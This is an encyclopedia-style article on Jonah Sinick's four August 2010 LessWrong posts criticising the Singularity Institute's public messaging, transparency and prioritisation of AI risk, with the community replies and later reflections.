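# Jonah Sinick's 2010 criticisms of the Singularity Institute and its messaging on AI risk

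## SIAI, LessWrong and the four posts of August 2010

In August 2010 Jonah Sinick, a graduate student in pure mathematics, published four posts criticising the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a small American nonprofit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. The posts appeared on LessWrong, a group blog about human rationality that one of SIAI's founders had started and many of its supporters read. Sinick shared SIAI's main concern, existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. He thought reducing it was ultimately more important than aid to poor countries, but that SIAI was poorly suited to the task. He argued that its staff made claims that put people off the subject and had not shown that AI deserved priority over other existential risks. He also thought donors had too little information to judge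 the organisation. SIAI renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013.

### SIAI and Friendly AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI, founded SIAI in July 2000 with Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki chronology, the founders first stated their purpose to the tax authorities as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". From 2007 the stated aim was to develop safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, and to foster a research community around it. The 2010 wording put "the theory and particulars" of safe self-improving AI first and added a general aim of improving humanity's chances of surviving future technology. That reads like a move away from building such an AI and toward working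 out how one could be safe, but that August Yudkowsky still wrote, in a reply under *Transparency and Accountability*, the last of Sinick's four posts, "I'll build Friendly AI for you if I can."

SIAI wrote on its website that humanity would probably create a powerful AI "in the coming decades" and that its own objectives were to ensure the development of friendly AI, prevent unsafe AI from causing harm, and encourage rational thought about the future of the species. Sinick based his account of SIAI's claims on this statement.

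Friendly AI was SIAI's name for a highly capable AI whose goals are reliably good for humanity. SIAI's case for working on it was roughly that researchers may one day build an AI that is good at AI research. It could design a better version of itself, which could do the same, and if the improvements came fast enough, the result would be an "intelligence explosion" ("FOOM" in LessWrong slang), a rapid rise far past human ability. Many goals look harmless in a weak system, but a very powerful one might pursue them by remaking the Earth in ways that kill everyone on it. SIAI concluded that somebody had to work out how to give an AI the right goals before anybody could build one that capable. Its researchers granted that the easy improvements might run out early and slow the rise, though they thought a fast one more likely.

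In the discussion under *Transparency and Accountability*, a commenter writing on SIAI's behalf gave a further reason to put AI first. The commenter called unfriendly AI "the largest known existential risk" and Friendly AI the most complete solution, since it would deal with the other risks as well. Someone who accepts both claims has little reason to fund work on pandemics or nuclear war instead. Sinick agreed that being able to deal with other risks would make a Friendly AI very desirable, but he thought human-level AI might be so far off that people would have to deal with those risks without its help. He also thought nobody yet knew enough to say with confidence which risk deserved top priority.

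Michael Vassar had been SIAI's president since February 2009. A few days before the first of Sinick's posts, Yudkowsky, by then a research fellow, said that Vassar was leading SIAI while he himself was writing a book. After the book, he planned to learn mathematics for a year and then return to Friendly AI research, "hopefully forever". He said that he led on questions such as what form an AI's goal system should take, but did not decide whom to hire. Sinick nevertheless drew his examples of damaging statements mostly from Yudkowsky.

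SIAI was a small organisation. One LessWrong reader looked up its 2008 tax filing and found three salaries totalling about $185,000. A supporter who called himself "only upper middle class" estimated that he had covered more than 3 percent of the year's operating costs. SIAI also reported losing $118,803 to theft in 2009, which an intern uncovered that November. On these figures, a few dozen donors of ordinary means could have significantly reduced SIAI's budget by withholding their money, as Sinick would ask them to do.

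SIAI's most visible activity was the Singularity Summit, a conference it had run every year since 2006. The "singularity" is the point at which machine intelligence far exceeds human abilities. The Summit was a large undertaking for a group of this size. *SIAI—An Examination*, a LessWrong review of the institute's tax filings, gives the reported cost of the 2007 event as $101,577. The 2010 Summit took place in San Francisco on 14 and 15 August.

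### LessWrong as a recruiting ground

Yudkowsky started LessWrong in February 2009 and seeded it with essays he had written for Overcoming Bias, a blog the economist Robin Hanson began in 2006. These essays, which readers call the Sequences, are mostly about cognitive biases and how to reason despite them, and only some concern AI. Members vote posts and comments up or down, and the totals appear as "karma" points.

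LessWrong was not an official organ of SIAI, but the two overlapped heavily. According to Timelines, SIAI called LessWrong "a key venue for SIAI recruitment" in its account of 2009, and added that many participants in its Visiting Fellows Program had first discovered the institute there. The program brought people to California to work temporarily on SIAI's projects. *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* (Salamon, 2009), a LessWrong post by SIAI's Anna Salamon, describes the program's beginnings, when 15 LessWrong members spent the previous summer in a big house in Santa Clara with whiteboards and a set of projects for reducing existential risk.

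So a critic who posted on LessWrong reached SIAI's donors, likely recruits and staff at once, and anyone could read the staff's replies.

### GiveWell and the skeptical prior

Sinick wrote as a donor, and his standards for charities came largely from GiveWell, a nonprofit that researches charities and recommends a few to individual donors. GiveWell's top-ranked charities in 2010 included VillageReach and Stop TB, which both work on health in poor countries. Sinick said in *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, his October 2010 post about how the series had gone, that he had until then donated only to VillageReach.

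He took from GiveWell the idea of a prior, the statistical term for what a person believes before seeing any evidence about a particular case. In *A conflict of Bayesian priors?* (2009), GiveWell considered what a donor should assume about a charity when there is no information either way. GiveWell thought most people assume that a charity is doing great things until someone shows that it is not. Its staff instead assumed that a charity was falling far short of its promises and very likely achieving little, unless they saw strong evidence of impact. They gave some charities zero stars out of three because so little information about them was available.

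Such a prior also limits how much a calculation can change a donor's mind. If a charity estimates that each dollar does an enormous amount of good, but the estimate rests on guesses, a donor who starts out skeptical will move only a little toward the charity's figure, because guesses are weak evidence. GiveWell calls this "regression to the prior" and cites it as the reason its staff give explicit cost-effectiveness estimates less weight than some others do. SIAI's case for donations depended on estimates of this sort, which multiplied a very large benefit by a probability that nobody could measure.

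Readers of GiveWell's blog objected in 2009. One of them, Ian David Moss, pointed out that "this charity has not demonstrated that it works" is a different statement from "this charity does not work", and warned that too high a standard would deny new approaches the money they need to prove themselves. GiveWell conceded that its method did not suit small, developing charities, whose funders often know the founders personally and can reasonably accept a high risk of failure for the chance of a large success. It still put the default odds of success low for large and small charities alike, and it did not advise casual donors to make such bets. SIAI was a small, unproven organisation of this kind, so a donor who knew its people well had some grounds for setting the skeptical prior aside, and much stronger grounds than a reader who knew them only from a blog.

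GiveWell had stated its prior for the fields it had studied most, international aid and equality of opportunity in the United States. Sinick himself extended it to existential risk, where he held that skepticism was even more justified. In *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, he took his reason from a LessWrong commenter, who argued that supporters of a speculative cause far in the future have no fixed point against which to check their biases. This seems right as far as it goes, since SIAI could have been wrong for decades without finding out, whereas a failed vaccination program would leave some trace in the data.

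GiveWell's Holden Karnofsky had already briefly assessed SIAI in *Singularity Summit* (2010), a post on GiveWell's blog dated 29 June. He wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion, but he did not consider SIAI a strong opportunity for a donor. He planned to attend the Summit and said he was open to changing his mind.

### Who "multifoliaterose" was

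Sinick wrote on LessWrong as multifoliaterose and later as JonahSinick. Comments under Karnofsky's post connect the two names. On 18 August 2010 a commenter there signed as "Jonah S." and referred readers to "my post titled 'Existential Risk and Public Relations'", the first of multifoliaterose's four LessWrong posts. Three days later, the commenter who answered for SIAI under the fourth post addressed multifoliaterose as "Jonah".

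The exchange that led to the signed comment also summarises Sinick's position. Paul Crowley, another LessWrong regular, had argued on the GiveWell blog that even the most efficient charity for people alive today could hardly match one that achieved a relatively small reduction in existential risk. Ian Turner replied that this holds only if one can be confident that the charity's work is effective, since an attempt to lower the risk might raise it. Sinick agreed with Turner. Crowley answered that confidence is unnecessary and that expected value is enough. The expected value of an action is the sum of its possible outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability, so a small chance of preventing extinction can outweigh a near certainty of a smaller benefit. "You are right," Sinick replied, but he added that in practice a donor has to take special care to check that an organisation is making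 a positive difference at all, "even with respect to a well considered expected value calculation".

Sinick accepted the "astronomical waste" argument that SIAI's supporters used, which holds that extinction would be so bad chiefly because it would rule out a vast number of future lives. But he questioned whether SIAI's own effect was positive and how large it was.

### From the July comments to the fourth post

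Sinick first criticized SIAI on LessWrong in comments in July 2010, where he put the expected value of funding it "near zero". When another commenter objected that this was too vague, he said instead that a dollar to SIAI did less good than a dollar to a charity like VillageReach or Stop TB. Vladimir Nesov, a frequent commenter who supported SIAI's work, suggested that he take his concerns to the institute directly. Sinick did, and corresponded with Vassar, but was left unsatisfied.

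In August, shortly before the Summit, a pseudonymous member called XiXiDu published *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, which drew more than 500 comments. XiXiDu could follow many of the individual arguments on LessWrong but could not tell whether the whole rested on anything solid, and compared it to a castle in the air. No third party had examined or peer-reviewed the reasoning, yet people were donating considerable sums. XiXiDu also asked why well-known people who had thought about the subject, such as the novelist Vernor Vinge and the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, seemed much less worried than Yudkowsky.

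Yudkowsky answered at length while preparing for the Summit. Much of his reply under *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* was a reading list, starting with his long written debate with Hanson about the speed of an intelligence explosion. On peer review, he thought XiXiDu had an unrealistic idea of what it takes to interest scientists, who would gain no prestige from the work. He told donors to discount each cause by the probability that its claims are true, then give everything to the one where one more dollar would have the highest expected benefit. The rule is standard economics, but applying it requires a probability, and XiXiDu was asking where that probability came from.

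Sinick thought XiXiDu's post had real faults but gave its author considerable credit for raising the subject. He wrote in October that this post, more than anything else, had prompted his own series. *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure* also helps to date the first post in the series to 14 or 15 August, since he began posting during the Summit. The dates of the other posts are on record.

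- 14 or 15 August, *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010): by making claims that outsiders find impossible to believe, SIAI's staff turn people away from existential risk, and donors should hold back their money until the staff take more care.
- 17 August, *Other Existential Risks*: SIAI has published no quantitative comparison showing that work on AI does more good at the margin than work on other existential risks, and so cannot claim this with confidence.
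- 19 August, *The Importance of Self-Doubt*: people who want to do good should treat doubting themselves as a moral duty, and Yudkowsky appears to have a greatly inflated idea of his own importance.
- 21 August, *Transparency and Accountability*: SIAI is not open enough about its work to earn donations, and money will do more good in a donor-advised fund, an account that a donor pays into now and makes grants from later, until a better existential risk charity comes along.

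The timing did not help Sinick. One commenter on *Existential Risk and Public Relations* said that nobody from SIAI had replied because they were all busy running the Summit, a conference full of AGI researchers, the audience they most wanted to impress. The commenter could not decide whether attacking SIAI's public relations that week was "very ironic or very Machiavellian". Some readers were also uneasy about a recent quarrel over a LessWrong post that Yudkowsky had deleted. One person responding to the same post by Sinick said that the quarrel had significantly lowered their estimate of SIAI's chances of success. Another doubted that anyone at the Summit who did not already read LessWrong had heard of it.

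Sinick had planned a longer series. In the second post he promised a later one on SIAI's third objective, encouraging rational thought, and on the GiveWell blog he said that explaining his position would take several more posts. He stopped at four, writing in *Transparency and Accountability* that criticising people did not come naturally to him and that he feared he would start to do more harm than good if he went on much longer. The series therefore never covered SIAI's work on rational thought, which was the part most LessWrong readers knew best.

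## The claim that SIAI's statements turned people away from existential risk

LessWrong readers often complained that governments and universities neglected existential risk, and Sinick agreed that more people should think about it. In *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, he argued that talking about the subject helps only if listeners find the speaker credible, and that a speaker they don't believe can leave them less willing to consider it than before.

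### How dislike of a speaker spreads to a cause

Sinick argued that listeners half-consciously mark down a speaker's claim if they cannot check it and find it hard to believe. He took this idea from Yvain, a well-known LessWrong writer, who compared the mind to the site's voting system. In Yvain's comparison, people add or subtract points for things like cats or atheism after each good or bad experience, then seek out whatever has a high total and avoid whatever has a low one. Listeners react more harshly if the claim looks like a bid for status. If they also know that the speaker campaigns on existential risk, the cause loses points along with the speaker. People who have no objection of their own also avoid the subject, because they do not want to be associated with claims that sound absurd.

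Sinick's argument applies even if Yudkowsky's claim about himself is true. Listeners who cannot verify a true claim will react to it much as they would to a false one, so on Sinick's account a speaker can raise existential risk by telling the truth. Proving the claim would therefore answer the argument only if listeners could follow the proof. In the comments, Sinick concluded that SIAI's staff should not express controversial views without giving abundant evidence for them.

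His main example was a video in which Yudkowsky described what would happen if a meteorite hit him. Michael Vassar would take over "responsibility for seeing the planet through to safety", and a colleague, Marcello Herreshoff, would have the job of "recognizing another Eliezer Yudkowsky if one showed up". Yudkowsky said he knew of nobody else at present who could take over the project. Sinick thought people would easily hear this as a claim that Yudkowsky's work had a higher expected value for humanity than almost anyone else's. One defender replied that Yudkowsky had been publishing arguments for that claim since 1997, at least ten novels' worth in all. Sinick had read about a thousand pages of this writing and found much insight in it, but nothing that established the claim.

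To show that such remarks did harm, Sinick cited the reactions of people he had met as a graduate student in mathematics. Most of those who had heard of Yudkowsky did not find his claims credible, and Sinick believed that this had made them less inclined to think about existential risk. This evidence is weak, because he gave no numbers and inferred the change in attitude without saying what these people had thought of existential risk beforehand. Some of them might have dismissed it anyway. The meteorite remark can hardly have done much damage, since a commenter found that the video had only about 500 views, probably most of them from sympathetic LessWrong readers. Sinick accepted this, but said he had picked the remark because it was concrete, and that milder statements of the same kind had spread further.

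One newcomer to LessWrong did support Sinick, calling his main point "if anything, an understatement". After reading Yudkowsky and others, this person had come to believe that the world should take technological risks much more seriously, but kept finding things on the site that outsiders would take for the work of cranks. The newcomer did not fully endorse any of Sinick's specific complaints, so this account supports the general worry about LessWrong's image more than the case against Yudkowsky's remarks about himself.

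Other commenters explained the hostility differently. Under the astronomical waste argument, work against extinction matters more than nearly everything else people do. One commenter pointed out that most people do not share that standard and may hear it as an attack on their own values, much as some people resent vegetarians. Sinick agreed completely. Another suspected that people resist any important idea that a peer brings them, because accepting it means admitting they failed to find it themselves. If either explanation is right, Yudkowsky would have met some of the same resistance even if he had been more modest.

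Airedale, an SIAI donor and former visiting fellow, added that books on catastrophic risks by two respected authors, the astronomer Martin Rees and the judge Richard Posner, did not seem to have had much impact either. So credibility is not enough to win people over, though a lack of it could still do harm.

### Why the direction of the effect was unknown

Even if Sinick was right about how people react, SIAI may not have done more harm than good. Suppose a speaker wins over five people, who each do 10 units of good for the cause, and puts off 40, who each do 1 unit of harm by ignoring or mocking it. The net effect is 5 × 10 − 40 × 1 = +10. If each person put off does 2 units of harm instead, the net effect is 50 − 80 = −30. The break-even point in this example is 1.25 units of harm per person put off. Nobody had measured anything that would show whether SIAI's own net effect was positive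 or negative.

Carl Shulman, a visiting fellow at SIAI, thought the institute had done some damage to the reputation of existential risk but had helped it on balance. Sinick said reasonable people could disagree about this. He accepted that if Shulman was right, a donation to SIAI would reduce existential risk, but he still advised donors to wait.

As Sinick understood their correspondence, Vassar believed that driving people away did almost no harm, because anyone such remarks could put off was too irrational to be of much use. Sinick warned that he might have misunderstood and invited Vassar to state his position publicly.

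Yudkowsky stressed the gains, saying he would rather have "a few really good rationalists as allies" than many mediocre ones who thought the idea was cool and then did nothing. He asked readers to think of him as concerned with the top 5 percent of an audience, but he still cared how far his ideas spread, because a larger audience has more people in its top 5 percent.

A reader new to the subject took this further, arguing that for fundraising, someone who thinks an organisation is crazy is no worse than someone who has never heard of it, so the organisation might do well by dividing opinion. This argument overlooks people whose hostility has consequences. Another commenter listed government funders, legislators, technology investors, military decision-makers and bright young people choosing careers as people whose views could matter a great deal. A legislator who already finds a subject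 ridiculous may vote against funding it, even if they might have listened had it been new to them.

Sinick replied that ability and openness to strange ideas are not closely correlated. Most people he had met who matched his intelligence were much less open than he was. He granted that it was irrational of them to dismiss Yudkowsky so quickly, but he did not think they were irrational in general, and he wanted them working on existential risk. This seems the best reply to both Vassar and Yudkowsky, because even someone who wants only a few excellent allies has reason to avoid outlandish claims if many excellent people cannot tolerate them. But the reply rests on Sinick's impression of his acquaintances, as his original argument did.

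### Candour and insincerity

Some readers had been drawn in by the habit that Sinick criticised. One had watched Yudkowsky's debates on Bloggingheads, a site for recorded video discussions, and would nervously wait for him to avoid questions that he could not answer directly "without sounding nuts". Instead he answered them directly and sounded reasonable. If he had waffled, the reader would have stopped listening. Yudkowsky replied that he was glad somebody had noticed. Another reader had become interested in SIAI because Yudkowsky's essays on rationality showed that he knew how to think, which made the reader willing to listen to him on stranger subjects.

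Sinick knew people like this too, and said he was claiming only that the average effect was bad. The comments could not show whether he was right, because the people Yudkowsky attracted had gathered on LessWrong and most of those he repelled had presumably gone elsewhere. Sinick's circle of mathematicians was not a representative sample either.

The admirer of the Bloggingheads debates also accused Sinick of recommending hypocrisy, and said that audiences see through it and despise it. Vladimir Nesov made the objection more precise, arguing that people can choose how confident they appear but not how confident they are, and that changing the appearance "is equivalent to lying". Another commenter asked what Yudkowsky should say if a potential donor asked whether SIAI's work was worth more than what everyone else was doing. The commenter thought donors were bound to ask this, and that "I can't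 tell you" would be an odd reply.

Sinick answered that organisations normally keep some opinions to themselves until asked. He also pointed out that a charity can be the best place for the next dollar without doing the most valuable work in the world, so it need not claim the latter when asking for donations. He returned to Nesov's objection that October in *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*. A speaker who gives reasons before the conclusion sounds less certain than one who starts with the conclusion, without lying. This works well in an essay but is less help to someone answering a question on camera, as Yudkowsky apparently was when he brought up the meteorite.

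Better presentation would not have satisfied everyone. JRMayne, another commenter, took Yudkowsky to be saying that he was the most important person in human history, and thought this so badly mistaken that it greatly lowered the odds of SIAI achieving anything. JRMayne would not donate even if Yudkowsky stopped saying such things, "because it appears he'll still be thinking those things". Unlike Sinick in his first complaint, JRMayne treated the remarks as evidence about Yudkowsky's judgment, so hiding the belief would only deprive donors of useful information. Sinick took up this complaint in his third post.

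### Self-doubt as a duty

*The Importance of Self-Doubt* (2010) begins by discussing an essay in which Yudkowsky told readers to take no pride in confessing their biases. Yudkowsky worried that people who are proud of a confession may become reluctant to fix the fault. Sinick accepted that humility can become an excuse for not improving, but he thought the advice removed something people need.

Sinick argued that people do what makes them feel good and avoid what makes them feel bad. Because thinking well of themselves feels good, they tend to fit new facts into a flattering story and reject those that do not fit. Telling them to be objective does not change this, because accepting an unwelcome fact still hurts. But if they are proud of seeing themselves as people who doubt themselves, accepting the fact also gives them some satisfaction, and refusing to look at it becomes painful too. Sinick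 called this "the only potential immunization" against self-serving stories.

That claim is too strong, and Sinick cited no research to support it. Outside criticism and checkable predictions also expose flattering stories, and they don't depend on how anyone feels about humility. The two positions are also closer than Sinick made them look, because a person could feel good about noticing a fault, as he wanted, and later about being rid of it, as Yudkowsky wanted.

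Sinick then applied the point to Yudkowsky, who, as far as Sinick could tell, believed himself to be at least nearly the most important person in history. Sinick based this partly on the fact that Yudkowsky had replied to JRMayne without disputing the claim JRMayne attributed to him, and had not responded when Sinick suggested a public disclaimer. Such silence is weak evidence, especially from someone who had just been busy with the Singularity Summit. Airedale pointed Sinick to *The Level Above Mine*, an essay in which Yudkowsky had publicly doubted his own abilities. Sinick added a note to his post saying that this significantly lowered his confidence in the charge, though he still wanted the disclaimer.

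Airedale also read the meteorite remark more charitably, as mainly a comment on how hard it would be to find someone willing to do Yudkowsky's research. Few people had the ability, and fewer still also wanted to make it their life's work. This reading would explain why Yudkowsky named Vassar, whose strengths lay elsewhere, as the person to take over responsibility. Airedale readily admitted that SIAI had public relations problems and doubted that anyone there would disagree. One was that outsiders still treated SIAI and Yudkowsky as the same thing. That had perhaps been largely accurate once, but the institute now had other researchers, officers and volunteers, and it ran the Summit. If so, Sinick's evidence about Yudkowsky was weaker evidence about the organisation than Sinick had assumed.

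### Claims about the world and claims about a person

Nesov thought that Sinick had conflated several questions that need separate answers. Some are about the world: whether it is in danger, whether Friendly AI is possible, whether it would help, and whether most people's work does little to save the world. Only one, whether a person's work contributes to Friendly AI, is about that person. If every answer is yes, the person's work matters more than most people's, and believing so is not a sign of vanity. A critic who thinks the conclusion absurd has to say which answer is wrong.

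Nesov added that the conclusion hardly depends on the person's talent, because if everything else holds, even a small contribution to Friendly AI is very important. He thought Yudkowsky did overestimate his own technical ability to contribute, but by less than Sinick suggested.

Other commenters disputed the premises. They argued that farmers and chip designers keep a technological society running, and only such a society could deflect an asteroid, so most people's work may contribute something. They also argued that a successful Friendly AI project would draw on a great deal of philosophy and technical work by people who never had such a project in mind. Sinick granted more than these critics did, telling Nesov that people working on Friendly AI could credibly believe their work had a higher expected value than that of 99.99 percent of the population, "maybe higher". But he did not accept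 that Yudkowsky could credibly rank himself above everyone who had ever lived.

Nesov's argument doesn't show that Yudkowsky is the most important person in history either, only that someone's work could matter more than most people's. Yudkowsky would also have to be very hard to replace. One commenter, citing Shulman, doubted that he is, arguing that if a problem is essential to safe AI, others will probably take it up once it becomes urgent.

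Yudkowsky replied to Sinick's statement that no human, however talented, can have good reason to believe himself the most important person in history without having visibly and decisively altered humanity's fate. He argued that this principle leads to an absurd conclusion. Almost nobody was working on reflective decision theory, which concerns how an agent should choose when it can examine and rewrite itself. If this work is critical to Friendly AI and somebody can know that it is, then the few people doing it have good reason to think themselves extraordinarily important, which Sinick's principle rules out. The principle therefore implies that nobody can know the work to be critical, a conclusion about AI drawn entirely from a rule about what people may think of themselves. Yudkowsky held that the only way to find out which problems matter for Friendly AI is to study Friendly AI, and said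 he therefore tried not to worry about how important the answer made him.

The argument works against the sentence as Sinick wrote it. Another commenter, khafra, replied that it fails against a weaker and more sensible reading. On that reading, Sinick was describing a reference class, a group of similar cases that gives a starting estimate. Most people who have believed themselves to be among the most important in the world, without visible achievements to support the belief, have been wrong. That should count heavily against the next person who believes it, though good enough evidence could outweigh it. Sinick said he had meant the weaker reading.

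The two arguments are compatible, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that one in a million people with such a belief is right, and that the evidence for one person's case is a thousand times more likely to exist if that person is right than if they are wrong. The chance that the person is right then rises to about one in a thousand. Yudkowsky was correct that the evidence has to come from studying AI, but as khafra argued, that evidence has to raise a very low initial estimate a lot. khafra left open whether the evidence about AI was strong enough.

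### "Less than 10^(-9)"

In the same discussion, Yudkowsky asked whether Sinick's post implied that nobody may ever believe they are saving the world. Sinick replied that he put the probability of Yudkowsky "succeeding in playing a critical role" in his Friendly AI project at less than one in a billion. Yudkowsky asked what Sinick thought he knew about Friendly AI that Yudkowsky did not. Another commenter found it ironic that Sinick was so overconfident right after criticising overconfidence.

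One reader made a crude estimate of at least one in ten thousand, compared with Sinick's one in a billion, and pointed out that it mattered even if Sinick did not find it convincing. If Sinick gave his own figure a 90 percent chance of being right and the reader's a 10 percent chance, the combined probability would be about one in a hundred thousand, roughly ten thousand times his own figure. A probability as low as one in a billion makes almost no allowance for the chance that the reasoning behind it is mistaken.

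Another commenter illustrated how extreme such numbers are with an imaginary machine that tests a belief. If the belief is true, the machine always prints a 1; if it is false, it prints 0 or 1 at random. Each 1 doubles the odds that the belief is true, so someone who starts at one in a billion should need about thirty in a row to reach even odds. Most people would accept the belief long before that, which suggests that they were never so sure it was false. A reply described when such tiny probabilities make sense. If a trillion variants of a belief exist, at most one is true, and somebody picks one blindly, then it is still very probably false even after thirty 1s in a row. Sinick would have needed an argument of that kind, but Yudkowsky was not picked blindly from the world's population.

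The figure also would not have shown that the work was unimportant. About seven billion people were alive in 2010, so a one-in-a-billion chance of saving them all is worth about seven lives in expectation, and far more if future generations count, as Sinick believed they did.

Nesov asked whether the estimate meant that the problem needed a billion researchers as good as Yudkowsky, and how that fitted with Sinick's remark about the 99.99 percent. On the first question, a commenter replied that one person has almost no chance of getting a couch down the stairs, but two can probably manage. A research community might likewise solve a problem that each member would have next to no chance of solving alone. Sinick said that this was a significant part of what he had in mind, and that SIAI should work with existing institutions instead of attempting Friendly AI by itself. Nesov thought it would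 be very hard to explain the problem to those institutions, and he worried that published tools could help somebody build a dangerous AI. Sinick agreed that this could justify secrecy, but said that people working in secret would have to meet very high standards of rationality and scruple, and he did not believe that SIAI's staff had met them.

In *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, Sinick said that he should have explained his reasons before giving such a low estimate, and that he had stated the claim too loosely. He had used Yudkowsky's "project" to mean an attempt by a dozen or fewer people to unilaterally build a Friendly AI that would then set off an intelligence explosion. A low probability is easier to defend for this much narrower target, though one in a billion still seems far too confident. He had not meant to include Yudkowsky's networking and advocacy, which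 he now said "may be positive and highly significant". This was considerably softer than his position in August, when he had written that Yudkowsky's public claims were increasing existential risk.

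## The case against giving AI priority and against donating to SIAI

After discussing how SIAI communicated, Sinick considered whether its claims were right in his second post, *Other Existential Risks*. He inferred two beliefs from SIAI's mission statement and Yudkowsky's writings. The first was that SIAI's work on AI and rational thought was the best way for an organisation with its resources to prevent an existential catastrophe. The second was that giving to SIAI was the most cost-effective way for donors to reduce existential risk. Some LessWrong members accepted only one of these claims, which is coherent because AI could be the most urgent risk while some other group is better placed to work on it.

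Sinick invited SIAI to confirm or correct his reading. SIAI later expressed much the same view in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, its answer to Karnofsky. SIAI called AI "probably the most important" existential risk and said it could reduce many kinds of AI risk more efficiently than other groups.

### The missing comparison

Sinick held that only a quantitative comparison could support the claim about AI. SIAI would have to estimate how much good its AI work did and compare that with an estimate for work on other risks. As far as he knew, it had published none of this.

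One commenter said such a comparison would need the probability p that a risk leads to existential disaster, the amount R that people already spend on reducing it, and the fraction f by which the risk would shrink if spending rose by 1 percent. The extra spending is 0.01R and lowers the probability of disaster by p·f, so each extra dollar lowers it by p·f / (0.01R).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI has a 10 percent chance of causing disaster, the world spends $1 million on preventing it, and another $10,000 would shrink the risk by 0.001 percent of its size. Each extra dollar then lowers the probability of disaster by one in ten billion. Suppose another risk has a 1 percent chance and $1 billion of spending, and another $10 million would shrink it by 0.1 percent of its size. Each extra dollar then lowers the probability by one in a trillion. AI work comes out a hundred times better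 per dollar, but this result depends on a guess about what the extra $10,000 would achieve, and the two would be equal if it achieved a hundredth as much.

Another commenter thought Sinick was asking for the impossible, because researchers who knew exactly which obstacles stood between them and human-level AI would be close to building it. The commenter thought the case for AI had to rest on looser arguments, such as that there are several routes to it and only one has to work. This is a fair answer about when AI might arrive, but it doesn't show how much a dollar to SIAI would help.

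Sinick had no better numbers for the alternatives. In the comments he suggested work on asteroid risk, which he did not consider a leading danger but thought might be cheap to address. A friend studying applied physics had put the cost at $100 million or less, and Sinick thought it might be around $10 million. Shulman doubted that the work was cost-effective.

### Five arguments for putting AI first

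Sinick answered five arguments for concentrating on AI. The one he considered decisive, if true, was that AI might come soon. Yudkowsky had said that people would build a superintelligence in "one to ten decades and probably on the lower side of that", but Sinick saw no good reason to believe this. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had challenged Yudkowsky on the point in a recorded debate, and Sinick found Yudkowsky's replies unconvincing. Sinick was less fair to the LessWrong member timtyler, who had worked out his own estimate. He had not yet read it but did not expect to find it compelling, mainly because Shulman had said that the survey it used suffered from selection bias.

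Sinick conceded more here than his own test required. If AI were coming soon, the danger would be more urgent, but a donor would also need to know whether anyone could do something useful about it. SIAI's work might still have made no difference.

Supporters also argued that a Friendly AI would protect humanity from the other risks. Sinick answered that those risks might strike long before anyone could build one, but this again depends on how soon a Friendly AI could be built.

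Nesov argued that humanity must eventually build a Friendly AI to survive in the long run and is doomed if it gets this wrong, so people might as well work on it now. Sinick respected this argument and thought it had some merit. But effort spent on Friendly AI can't also go toward preventing nearer disasters, and if one of those kills everyone, humanity will never reach the later problem. Nesov thought the benefits outweighed this drawback. Sinick disagreed, though his post gave no estimate to support his view.

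The fourth argument was that hardly anyone worked on the risks from advanced technology, so an extra person or dollar would achieve more there. Sinick replied that all existential risks got very little attention. He also warned Paul Crowley, who had made the argument, that people may neglect a problem because they know they can do nothing about it.

Shulman replied that governments and researchers mostly work on existential risks because of smaller, likelier versions of them. They study engineered diseases because an outbreak could kill many people without killing everyone, and they try to prevent nuclear war because of the expected casualties, not because of an unexpectedly severe nuclear winter. Climate change gets attention for similar reasons, and people can already observe it happening. AI had only begun to get this kind of attention, through a small field called machine ethics that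 had become more active because of military drones. Shulman also noted that people did little about AI risk in the early days of AI research, when researchers were fairly confident they would succeed soon.

This seems a good answer to Sinick's first point, since it gives a reason to expect AI to get less than its share. It also weakens the second, because if attention follows ordinary dangers, neglect is only weak evidence that a problem is hopeless. But Shulman did not show that the work would succeed, which the calculation above also requires.

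The fifth argument was that nuclear war or a shortage of resources would be very unlikely to kill everyone, so neither is an existential risk. Sinick answered that anything that permanently stops humanity from reaching a very good future counts as one, even if people survive. That follows from the usual definition, but his answer depends on the damage being permanent. A commenter cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. On that scale, a disaster that sets civilisation back 10,000 years is equivalent to 0.001 percentage points of existential risk, and making such a disaster 10 percentage points less likely is worth only as much as reducing existential risk by 0.0001 percentage points. Sinick accepted this and said he was concerned with permanent obstacles.

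The discussion then turned to whether a collapsed civilisation could recover. One commenter feared that survivors would lack easy energy, because people have already used up the most accessible oil and coal. Shulman thought survivors could grow fuel and use hydropower, and would probably recover, though he was not very confident. Another commenter pointed out that no society with even colonial-era technology had ever fallen back to a pre-industrial level, and thought such a fall would require the deaths of more than 99 percent of the population. If recovery is that likely, the case for working on nuclear war instead of AI is much weaker for someone who cares mainly about the very long term. Sinick's post did not address this argument.

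rwallace, a stronger critic, thought that SIAI's research actually made survival less likely. In this view, humanity is vulnerable as long as it depends on nonrenewable resources and lives on one planet, so it needs fast technological progress, and pen-and-paper work on friendliness would take the place of real research. It is hard to see how an organisation with three salaries could have slowed technology much.

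### Intelligence and rationality as credentials

Sinick also objected to Yudkowsky's reply to XiXiDu, who had asked why well-known thinkers were less worried about AI. Yudkowsky told XiXiDu to read his essays on quantum mechanics and discuss them with smart friends, who would turn out to be "not remotely close to the rationality standards of Less Wrong". Sinick took Yudkowsky to be saying that people should believe SIAI because its staff were very smart.

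Sinick answered with the example of Alexander Grothendieck, one of the greatest mathematicians of the twentieth century. In 1970 Grothendieck left his research institute and founded an ecological group because he had come to think human survival was more urgent than mathematics. A colleague with similar views found him too naive to work with politically. When the French presidential election of 1965 went to a second round, Grothendieck asked whether France would no longer have a president. Sinick concluded that Yudkowsky's ability to interpret quantum mechanics likewise had "no bearing" on his ability to plan for humanity's survival.

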